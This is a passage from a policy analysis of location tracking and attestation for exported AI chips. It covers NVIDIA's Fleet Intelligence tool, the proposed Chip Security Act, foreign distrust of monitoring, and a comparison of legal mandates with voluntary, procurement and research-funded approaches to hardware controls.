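Huang's broad position is that the United States does best when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. Controls that foreigners distrust could push them to other suppliers. At the December hearing, he said that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can't even switch a chip off.

China has shown how such distrust can spread. In July 2025, two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced in Congress, the country's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. No mandate existed, but the proposals alone gave the accusation some plausibility. A year later, according to the headline of Chow's report, Beijing denounced the chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains. China also wants its companies to buy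 Chinese chips, so its complaints would probably continue whatever Congress did.

Export controls have left NVIDIA with little to lose in China, so location checks would not change much there. It made $2.4 billion in the country last quarter from less advanced chips, but Faisal reports that it has told investors not to expect any revenue from China. The sales at risk are in countries that can lawfully buy advanced chips but might come to resent being monitored.

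BIS's November rule on remote access also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, says that honest customers who had already passed background checks now face new compliance requirements. He worries about "vilifying an entire region" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). But he would gladly install Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence if a promise to use it helped his customers get approval.

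Advocates argue that officials could approve chip sales they now refuse if they could verify where the chips went and how people used them. The IFP essay describes the possibility of selling chips widely, along with AI models that run only on hardware with built-in safeguards. It compares the present market to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers held back because they couldn't check a car's mileage and feared it was high, and says that market thrived once sellers could prove the mileage.

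The weak point of this argument is that nobody has promised looser export controls. A draft of the Chip Security Act suggested that better detection could allow them, but the Commerce Department would decide. Congress is considering the Act together with the AI Overwatch Act, which would tighten export controls. Foreign buyers would therefore get tracking first and easier access later, if at all. They would have more reason to accept tracking if the law tied it to easier access, for instance by granting faster licences to data centres that passed their checks.

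Open designs might also reduce distrust. Reber can say that NVIDIA's chips contain no backdoors, but the designs are closed, so customers can't confirm it, and neither could the Cyberspace Administration of China.

NVIDIA's new policy applies to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, rather than to every foreign buyer. If orders from neoclouds fall while orders from other foreign customers hold steady, the fear of lost sales has some basis. BIS could supply the rest of the evidence by reporting whether it approves licences faster, or more often, for customers who accept tracking.

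### A mandate compared with the alternatives

Governments can encourage hardware controls without requiring them by law.

| Approach | Whom it binds | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Every exporter of the chips it covers | Reaches companies that would otherwise refuse | Slow to write and hard to correct |
| A chip maker's own rules | Customers who want that maker's chips or its approval | Can start within months | The maker can relax them, and smugglers buy through other firms |
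| Procurement rules | Companies that sell AI services to the buyer | Create paying demand for attestation | No effect on anyone else |
| Public research funding | Nobody | Can produce and test an open design | Nobody has to use the result |

Voluntary adoption has moved quickly in the past year. NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free tool for customers who wanted to monitor their chips. Martin reports that it is open source and can also verify a GPU's integrity cryptographically. Eleven months later NVIDIA made it compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* repeats a report that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

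The threat of a law may have driven much of this progress. NVIDIA announced the new requirement three days before Huang appeared before the Senate, while Congress was deciding whether to include the chip bills in the defence package. If the bills failed, the company would have less reason to continue. Coverage is also still modest. Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs, fewer than a quarter of the 450,000 chips that, by one estimate, smugglers took into China in two years.

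Huang himself gave a good argument for involving the government. He told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling", and that the diversion happens after NVIDIA has sold its chips to server manufacturers. Asked about the firms that rent computing power from NVIDIA's buyers, he replied that "obviously they're not my customers". A law can apply to everyone who re-exports the chip, while a contract covers only NVIDIA's direct customers and perhaps the next buyer.

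NVIDIA no longer opposes every legal requirement. In its November announcement, it supported legislation to back the remote-access rules and said it would work with Congress against smuggling. It objects most strongly to kill switches. A location mandate that does not require one, like the June text, is fairly close to what the company now does voluntarily.

Procurement rules would work better for getting inference servers attested than for stopping smuggling, because smugglers have nothing to sell to the government. A government could refuse to buy an AI service unless the provider supplied attestation reports for the servers behind it. The buyer and the provider would both want the check to succeed, so it wouldn't have to withstand a hostile owner, and the government would gain no power over anyone else's machines. Companies already have commercial reasons to build the technology, as the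 private AI services from Apple and Google show, and a large public customer would give them another.

The IFP essay recommends research before regulation for controls that don't exist yet. It proposes a three-year public programme costing around $30 million, a little over 1% of what NVIDIA made in China last quarter. The money could go to competing teams, as it does at DARPA, the US defence research agency, or to a single non-profit team with fixed milestones. Either would aim to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions, then hand it to industry. The essay argues that no company has the skills, resources and incentives to build this alone. Its author also wrote the flexHEG reports, so the programme would fund the author's own line of work, but little money would be lost if it failed.

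Timing is the difficulty. A programme that began in early 2027 would finish in 2030, after much of the construction it is meant to influence. A mandate written now could take effect sooner, but for anything beyond location it would require companies to install technology that nobody has shown to work, and might lock them into a poor design for years.

The case for a location mandate will be easier to judge by the end of 2027, when the Chip Security Act's rules would take effect if it passes this month. NVIDIA could publish the share of its exported GPUs that report their location, and BIS could compare those reports with its own inspections. A legal requirement would add little if nearly all the chips reported their location and inspections found few missing. Voluntary adoption would have failed if coverage stayed low, or if the missing chips belonged to firms that had never installed the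 reporting tool.
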